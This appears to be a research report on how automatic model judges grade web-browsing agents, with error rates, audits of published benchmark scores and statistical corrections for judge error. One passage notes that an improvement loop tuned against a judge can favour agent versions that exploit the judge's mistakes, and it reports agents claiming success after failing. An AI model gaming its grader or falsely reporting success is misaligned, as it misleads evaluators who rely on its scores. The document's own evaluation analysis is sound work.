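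The tasks and the length of the attempts changed too. The 2024 attempts were short enough for the judge to receive every screenshot. In this retest, the judge receives at most the last 30, so it would miss the first 17 in an attempt with 47.

Finally, the human grading became stricter. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an unsupported claim is enough to fail an attempt. On Online-Mind2Web, reading the verifier's explanations then led human graders to label attempts even more strictly.

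A more recent audit shows that the method can still agree well with people on suitable tasks. *TeleGen* (2026), a study of software that generates web applications, used the WebVoyager method to check whether the applications worked. One annotator graded 60 of the attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 54 of them, a kappa of 0.80. The sample was chosen to contain 30 passes and 30 failures, but kappa would be about 0.78 at the judge's actual pass rate. These small, newly generated applications are probably easier to judge than live shopping sites.

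### Ego2Web: a strict GPT-4o judge

GPT-4o is not lenient in every setting. *Ego2Web* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a benchmark of 500 tasks that each begin with a first-person video. For example, an agent might see a toaster in the video and have to report whether Amazon or eBay sells it for less. Six agents attempted the tasks, and three people graded each attempt by majority vote.

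GPT-4o's average agreement with people was 74.7% with the WebVoyager method, 78.4% with WebJudge and 84.0% with Ego2WebJudge, a version of WebJudge that also receives the relevant part of the video. The video probably accounts for much of Ego2WebJudge's gain, because without it a judge can't always tell whether the agent found the right item, such as a toaster. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a newer model, but its average agreement with people was lower with all three methods, at 70.7%, 76.1% and 80.8%.

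The next table compares the human success rates with those from Ego2WebJudge on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Human success rate | GPT-4o success rate | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 26.4% | 19.4% | −7.0 points | 86.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 32.8% | 27.2% | −5.6 points | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 26.8% | −3.8 points | 84.0% |
| SeeAct | 34.2% | 26.8% | −7.4 points | 85.6% |
| Browser Use, GPT-4.1 | 44.4% | 47.6% | +3.2 points | 83.6% |
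| Browser Use, Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6% | 51.4% | −7.2 points | 80.4% |

GPT-4o understated the success of five of the six agents. Across all six, these figures imply that it passed about 9% of failures and rejected about 27% of successes. With WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web, it had overstated every agent's success. Having to match an object in a video may have made it reject attempts when it was unsure of the match. Evaluators cannot assume that GPT-4o's errors always inflate scores.

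### NavEval: reading what the browser requested

NavEval, the judge from *WebRetriever* (July 2026), uses the requests that the browser sends to the website, which none of the screenshot-based judges receives. If the agent sets a price limit of $200, for example, the browser usually sends a request containing that value, which can show that the limit was set even if no screenshot shows the filter. NavEval records these requests during the attempt, discards irrelevant ones and removes random fields. The model then receives the remaining requests with the task, the actions, the web addresses visited and the final screenshot.

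*WebRetriever* compares judging methods on its own tasks, which cover 800 websites. The table shows each method's average agreement with human judgments of attempts by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | 66.0% | 77.9% |
| WebJudge | 71.7% | 81.2% |
| NavEval | 86.4% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o given the page requests agreed with people more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with either older method. The human reviewers worked separately from NavEval's developers and never saw its verdicts, so their labels don't have the problem that affects the Universal Verifier's Online-Mind2Web result.

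These three agents usually failed, though, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with people on about 85% of attempts at the standard navigation tasks, and on about 77% when the agents also received written instructions for the site. The WebVoyager judge on GPT-4o scored below both figures, and NavEval on GPT-4o scored only slightly above the higher one.

NavEval's main limitation is that it has been validated only on whether the agent reached the right page with the right settings. On a separate set of 100 tasks that also required an answer, people found that a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent reached the right page in 43% of attempts but gave the right information in only 21%. An evaluator cannot tell from page requests whether the agent's answer was correct. The evaluator also has to record those requests during the run, so NavEval cannot grade old attempts for which only screenshots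 remain.

### Judges that investigate for themselves

Other recent judges can choose which evidence to examine. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from Google and the University of Hong Kong that first explores the available evidence, then writes a rubric and decides what to check next. On a phone or desktop computer, it can open files and query databases after the agent has finished. If the agent says it saved a note, the judge can check whether the note exists, but it cannot treat the agent's message as proof.

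VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and in these live tests it can return no verdict. On three phone and desktop benchmarks, its false positive rates were 5% to 14%, compared with 15% to 28% for a simpler judge using the same Gemini 3 Flash model. It reached a verdict on 70% to 82% of attempts.

VeriCUA cannot read the databases behind websites such as shops, so it judges web attempts from recordings, and its advantage there is smaller. On WebArena it agreed with the reference labels on 82.7% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for the best of three other judges. In the 23% of attempts where the recording was inconclusive, it fell back on the model's initial judgment.

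A different system with the same name, described in *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (2026), repeats the agent's actions in a fresh environment before checking the result. That would be risky on a live site, where repeating the actions could place a second order.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that tools help judges. Those that could search the web or inspect files scored 0.13 higher on F1 than those limited to the record, but still averaged only 0.72. The tests covered search, data and office tasks, not purchases or bookings on live websites.

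*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 27 judge models on 1,019 attempts, some of them on live websites. Three people labelled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges shared a tendency to accept false successes, in which an agent says it has finished but has failed, so this problem affects newer models as well as GPT-4o. On the 284 hardest attempts, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. The annotators had also disagreed on most of these attempts, so the scores are a poor guide to routine grading.

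## How published success rates were graded

Success rates on the same benchmark are comparable only if the teams used the same tasks and grading method. Teams have rarely done this on WebVoyager. In March 2026, Akkil and colleagues compared the procedures behind 11 published WebVoyager results and found differences in the tasks, the evidence the judge received and whether people did the grading.

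### One benchmark, many procedures

The table covers nine of the 11 results. The other two come from later versions of Agent-E and Google DeepMind's Project Mariner.

| Agent | Tasks | Who graded the attempts | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager agent | 643 | A model and people, separately | 57% |
| Wilbur | 643 | A model, with 1 screenshot | 53% |
| Runner H | Unknown | A model, with 5 screenshots | 67% |
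| Convergence | 640 | A model, with 15 screenshots, then people checked every verdict | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A model | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | A model, then people rechecked the attempts it had not passed | 89% |
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per task, by majority | 83.5% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Unknown | 87% |

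The number of screenshots the judge receives can alone change how the agents rank. In the original WebVoyager study, GPT-4V gave the same attempts a success rate more than 10 points higher when it received every screenshot instead of one. Wilbur and the WebVoyager agent are only four points apart, so the table doesn't show which was better.

Removing tasks can change a success rate almost as much. Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, reports 89.1% on 586 tasks (two fewer than the audit lists), or about 522 successes. If the 57 removed tasks had counted as failures, the rate would have been 81%. That figure is too low because some of those tasks were no longer possible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many of the tasks Browser Use had labelled "impossible" were only difficult.

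Skyvern kept more of the tasks but rewrote many of them. One original task asks for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe, and Skyvern's version accepts 4.5 stars. An agent may have to look through several pages of results to find a perfect rating, so the new task is easier.

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which sells Agent-E, so they have a commercial interest in these comparisons. The audit recommends human grading, which is how the company had tested Agent-E. Only one person graded each Agent-E task, which weakens that result too.

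### Rechecking only the failures

Browser Use's judge labelled each attempt "success", "failure" or "unknown". People then reviewed the failures and unknowns and corrected any mistakes. They did not review the successes, so the corrections could raise the score but not lower it.

Let H be the human success rate, and let FP and FN be the judge's wrong passes and wrong rejections as shares of all attempts. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they remove FN and leave FP in place:

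before the review: H + FP − FN

after the review: H + FP

WebJudge on GPT-4o passed about 215 of Operator's 300 attempts on Online-Mind2Web, including 43 failures, and rejected 12 successes. Reviewing only the rejections would correctly add those 12 successes, but it would raise the score from 71.8% to 75.7%, further from the 61.3% that human graders found.

Having people review only the runs a judge rejected can help if the judge is very strict. WebJudge on o4-mini rejected about 40 of Claude 3.7's successes and passed 13 of its failures, so it understated the success rate by 9 points. Correcting only the wrong rejections would leave the rate about 4 points too high. This kind of review brings the score closer to the human-graded one only if wrong rejections outnumber wrong passes by more than two to one. Browser Use did not publish figures for either kind of error, so the size of the effect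 on its 89% success rate is unknown. Convergence avoided the problem by having people check every verdict.

### The "20–40% disagreement" figure

Akkil and colleagues argue for human grading by stating that automatic judges for WebVoyager disagree with people on 20–40% of attempts. They cite Xue and colleagues for this figure, but that study compared several judging methods on Online-Mind2Web, which has harder tasks and longer attempts than WebVoyager.

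In that comparison, the average rate at which GPT-4o judges disagreed with people ranged from 16% for WebJudge to 33% for AgentTrek. On WebVoyager's own tasks, GPT-4V had disagreed with people on 15% to 25% of attempts, depending on how many screenshots it received.

The recommendation doesn't depend on the higher range, because the best agents in the audit are only a few points apart and a judge that is wrong on 15% of attempts can easily rank them in the wrong order. The Universal Verifier's much lower score for Fara-7B suggests that the disagreement on WebVoyager may also be larger for other agents.

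### Operator's three scores

OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator completed 87.0% of WebVoyager tasks. In two later evaluations of Operator, human graders found much lower success rates.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Grading | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | WebVoyager, with some tasks removed | Listed as unknown in the audit | 87.0% |
| Akkil and colleagues | 535 revised WebVoyager tasks | Two people per task | 68.6% |
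| Xue and colleagues | 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks | Two people per task, and a third if they disagreed | 61.3% |

OpenAI may have disclosed at least part of its grading method. The introduction to its *CUA eval extra information* (2025) lists scoring procedures among the document's contents, along with prompts and model settings.

The tasks also changed between the 87% and 68.6% results, so a lenient judge may not explain the whole drop. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original tasks were very easy, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may know without opening a browser. They replaced such tasks with harder ones. In one new task, the agent must find an Adobe press release and report the company's earnings target for the next quarter.

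A rough calculation suggests that this substitution explains only part of the drop. If easy tasks made up 15% of OpenAI's list and Operator completed all of them, its overall score of 87% would mean that it completed 84.7% of the rest (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.847 = 0.87). Akkil and colleagues describe about 10% of their revised tasks as needing deeper reasoning, longer navigation or changing content. Even if Operator had failed all of these and completed 84.7% of the others, it would have scored about 76%.

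The remaining 7 or 8 points could come from the grading or from other changes to the rules. The revised benchmark is stricter about switching to another website, which the original allowed, but it lets evaluators repeat an attempt after a CAPTCHA or website outage. The mix of websites also matters, since Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking to 100% on Apple. Isolating the judge's effect would require human and automatic verdicts on the same WebVoyager attempts by Operator, which nobody has published.

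Operator's two human-graded scores also differ by 7 points, and a lenient automatic judge can't have caused that difference. The effect of the judge is known only for Online-Mind2Web, where WebJudge scored the same attempts at 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. Switching the judge model therefore changed Operator's score by 13.5 points, about half the gap between 87% and 61.3%.

The change of benchmark also reversed the ranking of Browser Use and Operator. Browser Use's reported WebVoyager score was two points higher, but on Online-Mind2Web, where humans graded both agents on the same tasks, Operator completed about twice as many.

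### GPT-4o as the replacement judge

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4V, teams that kept the WebVoyager method often replaced that model with GPT-4o, but in different ways.

*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from H Company, which also makes Runner H. The team kept the original WebVoyager prompt, gave GPT-4o the last five screenshots and took the majority of three verdicts on each attempt. Voting reduces random variation between calls, but it can't correct a mistake that all three verdicts share. Surfer 2 scored 97.1% on a 590-task subset chosen by another developer, Magnitude. The team moved tasks that depended on Google to Bing to avoid being blocked.

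Surfer 2's score of 97.1% corresponds to about 17 recorded failures in 590 attempts. Andreux and colleagues write that grading by language models has an error rate of 5–10%, which would be 30 to 59 grading errors, more than the number of recorded failures. The score supports the conclusion that Surfer 2 was very good at these tasks, but it doesn't support a comparison with another agent that scored 94% or 95%.

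Before Surfer 2 returns an answer, GPT-4.1 checks it against the task, the agent's actions and the most recent screenshots, and has the agent continue working if it finds a problem. This should improve the answers, but it also means that GPT-4.1 has already missed many of the mistakes that remain. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model judging similar evidence, may miss them for the same reasons. Andreux and colleagues did not report a human check of GPT-4o's verdicts.

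Surfer 2 reportedly solved every task at least once in ten attempts. This measure is especially sensitive to wrong passes, because a single one marks the task as solved. If an agent fails a task ten times and the judge wrongly passes 5% of failures, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the judge wrongly passes 20% of failures, the chance is 89%. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. They would be lower if the judge tended to make the same decision on every attempt at a task.

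*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation*, a February 2026 paper from LG AI Research, used GPT-4o as the judge because GPT-4V was no longer available, and gave it the last 15 screenshots. The paper excluded 55 tasks and reported a 64.5% success rate for a newly trained agent. The best older agent in its comparison, the WebVoyager agent running on GPT-4V, scored 57.1%.

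The 7.4-point lead is not reliable, because GPT-4V graded the older agent. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same agent scored 63.0%, and the version running on GPT-4o scored 64.1%. Against those scores, the new agent's lead is at most 1.5 points. This comparison is still inexact because of the excluded tasks, the number of screenshots and possible differences between versions of GPT-4o, but most of the apparent improvement could come from changing the judge.

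The LG team had GPT-4o grade its agent's attempts three times and got almost identical success rates. This shows that the judge was consistent, but repeating the grading could not show whether it was accurate.

The same paper shows how much a score can depend on the judge's inputs. On BookingArena, a set of 120 travel-booking tasks, GPT-4o checked each requirement separately. With only the final screenshot, it gave Claude's Computer Use agent a success rate of 12.6%. Adding the web address raised this to 16.8%, and adding the list of actions raised it to 21.8%. The web address often contained useful evidence, such as the selected dates. The action list was more misleading, because when it showed that the agent had typed "New York", GPT-4o often assumed that the text had reached the right field. Verdicts based on the action list matched human verdicts less well, so the team left it out.

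### What happens when the judge is retired

GPT-4o is close to being withdrawn. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to developers through its API, which automatic judges use (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has since set dates for ending API access too.

| Model | Role in this research | API shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Original WebVoyager judge | December 6, 2024 |
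| computer-use-preview | OpenAI's computer-use model for developers | July 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | First release | October 23, 2026 |
| o4-mini | Recommended model for WebJudge | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Judge in the Online-Mind2Web study | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Judge in AgentRewardBench | January 14, 2027 |

The earlier dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the January dates from a newer version of the same page. The last two versions of GPT-4o therefore still work as of early December 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement and says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a retired model.

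After January 14, most researchers will be unable to repeat an old GPT-4o evaluation exactly, grade a new agent with the same judge, or measure GPT-4o's error rate on the kinds of attempts that newer agents produce. A published prompt doesn't solve this, because a different model can apply the same prompt much more strictly, as GPT-5.2 did.

Old results will still be useful if the team saved the screenshots, actions and answers, because other researchers can have people or a newer judge grade them. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because the websites will have changed and the agent's own model may also be gone. To compare future scores with old ones, evaluators could use GPT-4o's remaining weeks to grade one set of saved attempts with both GPT-4o and its replacement. The difference would show how much the change of judge affects the score, at least for those agents.

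The retirement of o4-mini also affects current practice, because the OSU NLP Group still specifies it for WebJudge, and any replacement would need its own comparison with human labels. The same applies to WebJudge-7B, which also depends on a retiring OpenAI model for its verdicts.

### Scores near 97% on Online-Mind2Web

The official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard uses human grading as its main measure, and human graders gave its highest scores. Careerflow lists Hark's Handoff agent at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3%, a difference of one task.

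On July 1, Kohli (2026) announced that Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web, and describes the company as having no stake in the result. The companies being tested pay for the grading, although the listed price doesn't depend on the score.

Other scores in the same range come from different grading methods. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports that Browser Use's newer agent scored 97% according to a judge the company built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Yutori published a chart in July 2026 that combines official human-graded scores with several unofficial ones and marks which are which.

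| Agent or model | Success rate | Source of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.67% | People, on the official leaderboard |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People, on the official leaderboard |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own automatic judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI, with no published judge |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Yutori, following the official guidelines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase's own automatic judge |

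Müller gives a good reason for replacing the original judge. Browser Use's agent now writes code to read web pages and can collect information that never appears in a screenshot. A screenshot-based judge may treat such information as invented.

Browser Use also used its judge to improve the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly changed the software, tested it and kept the promising versions. A process like this can favour versions that benefit from the judge's mistakes as well as versions that do better work. Müller writes that the team aligned the judge with human graders and kept some tasks out of the improvement loop, but gives no agreement rate. The company used all 300 tasks and published its results and verdicts, so others can check the 97% success rate by hand.

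OpenAI's 92.8% for GPT-5.4 is harder to assess. Yutori places it on the leaderboard's automatic track, but Müller notes that OpenAI published neither the judge nor per-task results. In the original study, WebJudge on o4-mini rejected at least 16% of each agent's successes. At that rate, a perfect agent would score at most 84%. OpenAI therefore probably used a different judge, or GPT-5.4's successes were much easier for WebJudge to recognise.

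The official leaderboard also has problems. Careerflow's page lists a GPT-5.4 agent called ACT-2 at 57.3%, the same score that Yutori's chart gives for ACT-1, an agent from August 2025. This is probably a copying error. The task list has also changed slightly. The top two agents' percentages fit a list with 141 medium and 76 hard tasks, compared with 143 and 74 in the original study. This hardly affects a comparison with Operator's 61.3%, but it could change the order of two agents that are one task apart.

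The top score on Princeton University's separate *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard is 42.33%, for SeeAct running on GPT-5. This doesn't contradict the 97% results, because the leaderboard's newest models date from August 2025 and its organisers have paused updates.

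## Correcting a success rate for judge error

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can use simple arithmetic to estimate the true success rate from the one the judge reports. The estimate is accurate only if those error rates hold for the agent being evaluated.

### The correction formula

Let H be the agent's true success rate, as people would measure it, and J the share of attempts the judge passes. FPR and FNR are the judge's false positive and false negative rates. The judge passes most of the successes and some of the failures:

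J = H × (1 − FNR) + (1 − H) × FPR

Solving for H gives the correction:

H = (J − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, the estimator assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, meaning that it passes a larger share of successes than of failures.

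When Rosset and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the WebVoyager method on WebTailBench, it had a false positive rate of 0.45 and a false negative rate of 0.24. The table shows the success rates that a judge with those error rates would report.

| True success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Judge's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 30.4% | 27.0% | 57.4% |
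| 60% | 45.6% | 18.0% | 63.6% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 0% | 76.0% |

The judge has a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.24 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.45. These errors multiply every true difference between agents by 1 − 0.24 − 0.45 = 0.31, so a 20-point difference shrinks to about 6 points. The measured success rate is correct only for an agent that succeeds about 65% of the time, which is FPR / (FPR + FNR). Lee and colleagues show that the measured rate is too high below this point and too low above it.

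The correction divides by the same 0.31, which magnifies any mistake in the error rates. With Rosset and colleagues' false positive rate of 0.45, a reported 57.4% corrects to 40%, but if the rate were really 0.40, it would correct to 48%. Their estimate comes from only about 59 failures, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.32 to 0.58. Over that range, the corrected success rate falls from about 57% to zero.

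### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

If a judge has the same error rates for two agents, it understates the difference between their success rates but ranks them correctly, apart from chance. If its error rates differ between the agents, it can rank them in the wrong order.

On Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge with GPT-4o had a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 16% for Claude 3.7. For Operator, the rates were 37% and 6%. Suppose the judge has those rates for two new agents, A and B, and that A succeeds on 65% of tasks and B on 60%:

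A: 0.65 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.28 = 64.4%

B: 0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.37 = 71.2%

Agent A is really 5 points ahead, but the judge puts it almost 7 points behind.

### Repeat runs and majority votes

Averaging several runs of a judge reduces the errors that vary from run to run (noise) but not those that stay the same (bias). Averaging the three WebJudge runs by Xue and colleagues would reduce the standard deviation of the success rates from 1.1 points to about 0.6, but it would not change the 7.8 points by which GPT-4o overstated success on average.

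Majority voting reduces a judge's errors only if they vary between verdicts. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of passing any failed attempt, and each verdict is independent. The majority of three verdicts will then pass a failed attempt only 10.4% of the time. But if the judge always passes the same 20% of failures and rejects the rest, voting changes nothing. Voting increases errors when each verdict is more likely to be wrong than right. If a convincing false answer misleads the judge 70% of the time, it misleads the majority of three independent verdicts 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

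Combining different judges should help more if they make different mistakes, but it does not guarantee a correct result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers combined several judges, kept a separate validation set and had two people score a random subset. The study produced a highly significant but false result, even though the combined judge reached "substantial agreement" with people.

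Grading more attempts doesn't remove bias either. If the judge in the first table graded 1,000 attempts by the 40% agent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 54% to 60%. The interval is narrow because it accounts only for chance in which attempts the judge graded, not for the judge's errors.

### Error rates from another agent

On Operator's attempts, WebJudge with o4-mini had a false negative rate of 15.7% and a false positive rate of 17.2%. Those rates would cap even a perfect agent's score at about 84%, and correcting a reported 97% gives an impossible answer:

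(0.97 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.157 − 0.172) = 119%

Even allowing for sampling error in the false negative rate, the ceiling on a judge-graded success rate is between about 78% and 89%. A judge-graded 97%, such as the one from Browser Use's own judge, is therefore not possible under the error rates measured on Operator.

A correction can also produce a believable number that is wrong. Applying WebJudge's error rates on Operator to other agents would raise its score for Yutori's Navigator from 64.7% to 70.8% and for Google's Gemini 2.5 agent from 57.3% to 59.8%. The corrected scores are closer to the human scores but still 8 and 9 points below them, respectively.

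The correction sometimes moves the score in the wrong direction, as it did for the Online-Mind2Web attempts that Rosset and colleagues regraded with the Universal Verifier.

| | Fara-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that WebJudge passed | 23% | 49% |
| Successes that WebJudge rejected | 17% | 24% |
| WebJudge's success rate | 32.2% | 62.0% |
| Universal Verifier's success rate | 15.8% | 48.6% |

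"Failures" and "successes" here are the Universal Verifier's verdicts, so these error rates measure disagreement with the verifier, not with people. Correcting GPT-5's 62.0% success rate with the error rates from Fara-7B gives 65%, which is further from the verifier's 48.6% than the uncorrected score.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case on MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

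The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed a wrong result that had looked certain, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Each new agent therefore needs its own human labels, and with a judge this weak, even those may not be enough for a useful Rogan-Gladen correction.

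### Combining a judge with a human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use those new labels without estimating the two error rates separately. People label a random sample of the agent's attempts, and the judge grades all of them. The evaluator then measures how far the judge's success rate is from the human one on the sample, and removes that difference from the judge's rate on the rest:

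corrected rate = judge's rate on the rest − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, each at a different task, and people label a random sample of 100. People pass 63 of the 100. The judge passes 60, because it rejects 10 of the successes and passes 7 of the failures. On the other 900 attempts, the judge passes 58%. The corrected rate is 58 − (60 − 63) = 61%.

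Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. It can be written in terms of D, the share of the sample on which the judge and people disagree, and G, the gap between their success rates:

standard error = √[ J(1 − J)/n + (D − G²)/m ]

Here n is the number of attempts that only the judge graded, J is the share of those it marked as successful, and m is the number of human labels. With D = 0.17 and G = −0.03, the standard error is 4.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 61% ± 8.7 points.

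The same data give different results under other methods:

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 900 attempts | 58% | ±3.2 points, ignoring judge error |
| Human labels alone, 100 attempts | 63% | ±9.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 60% | ±12.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61% | ±8.7 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 62% | ±7.5 points |

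The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from human labels alone. The method uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence that 63 of the 100 attempts succeeded. PPI++ starts from the human success rate and adjusts it according to the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when they are less informative. In this example, it makes 100 labels about as useful as 159 labels without a judge.

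Chen and colleagues found a larger difference on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and only 41 to 49 human labels, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the labelled attempts have a different success rate from the rest, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) becomes biased when the success rates differ, as they may if the labels come from an older agent or from a sample that deliberately balances successes and failures. But judges' error rates differ between web agents, so it is safer to label a random sample of the new agent's own attempts. With such a sample, PPI++ is the better choice.

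### How many labels an evaluator needs

If the judge has graded so many attempts that their sampling error is negligible, the standard error formula gives a rough sample size for plain prediction-powered inference:

number of labels ≈ 4 × (D − G²) / (margin of error)²

The table applies this to two judges from earlier sections and compares them with human labelling alone.

| Method | Disagreement with people | Labels for ±10 points | Labels for ±5 points |
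|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, 60% success rate | – | about 90 | about 370 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, on Operator | 16% | about 60 | about 250 |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, on Fara-7B (WebTailBench) | 33% | about 130 | about 500 |

The evaluator would need more labels with the GPT-4o judge than without a judge. PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge little weight, but it also gains little from it. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is too poor to use if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is below 0.2, and the figure should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worthwhile. The published rates imply a squared correlation of about 0.10 for the GPT-4o judge and 0.44 for WebJudge on Operator.

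Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels give a Rogan-Gladen interval less than 10 points wide when the judge passes 30% of attempts, with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%. That figure applies to a corrected success rate of zero, because a judge with those error rates would pass 30% of attempts by an agent that never succeeded. If the same judge passed 70% of attempts, their formula would require about 550 labels, compared with about 340 for human labelling alone.

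They acknowledge that human labelling alone is sometimes more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their condition for the correction to do better implies that a judge with two equal error rates must have both below about 15%, even with unlimited judge-graded attempts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

These calculations assume attempts are independent, which is untrue when several agents attempt the same tasks. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, estimate that 200 AgentRewardBench trajectories on 68 tasks carry as much information as 91 independent ones. Ignoring this would make an interval about a third too narrow. They recommend calculating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, with all their attempts. An evaluator can also spread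 the labels over as many tasks as possible.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this kind of resampling in a study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs as similar or not, and people labelled 164 pairs to measure its errors. To calculate each interval, the researchers resampled whole papers and redrew the error rates 10,000 times. They state that the correction assumes the error rates are the same across all pairs, which resampling cannot check.

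Comparing two agents takes more labels than scoring one. With a judge as accurate as WebJudge was on Operator, measuring the difference between two agents to within 5 points would take about 500 labels for each agent, if their errors were independent. Online-Mind2Web has only 300 tasks, so people could grade every attempt instead. A labelled sample is more useful when developers have thousands of attempts from repeated runs.

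Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to report statistics, but that is only the minimum for running the calculation. Fiedler recommends publishing the number of labels, the judge's error rates with intervals, and whether the labels came from each model or only one. Readers can then check whether a correction is credible.

### A local check: StructAgent

*StructAgent* (July 2026) compared its Qwen judge with human labels on 150 attempts. They agreed on 129, while the judge passed 7 attempts that people had labelled failures and rejected 14 that people had labelled successes. The paper reports these errors as 4.7% false positives and 9.3% false negatives, but both are shares of all 150 attempts. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses false positives as a share of human-labelled failures and false negatives as a share of human-labelled successes. Readers cannot calculate either rate without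 the number of human-labelled successes.

The judge understated the success rate by 4.7 points on the 150 attempts, although the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 point too high to 11 points too low. If those attempts are representative, adding the 4.7 points would raise StructAgent's reported 52.3% on Mind2Web to about 57%.

The check is less helpful for comparing agents. With Qwen3.5-27B as the backbone, StructAgent scored 52.3% and its closest competitor, Agent S3, scored 51.7%. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the scores were 47.3% and 46.0%. The paper does not break down the judge's errors by agent, and a difference of one or two points in those errors between the two agents would be enough to reverse either result.
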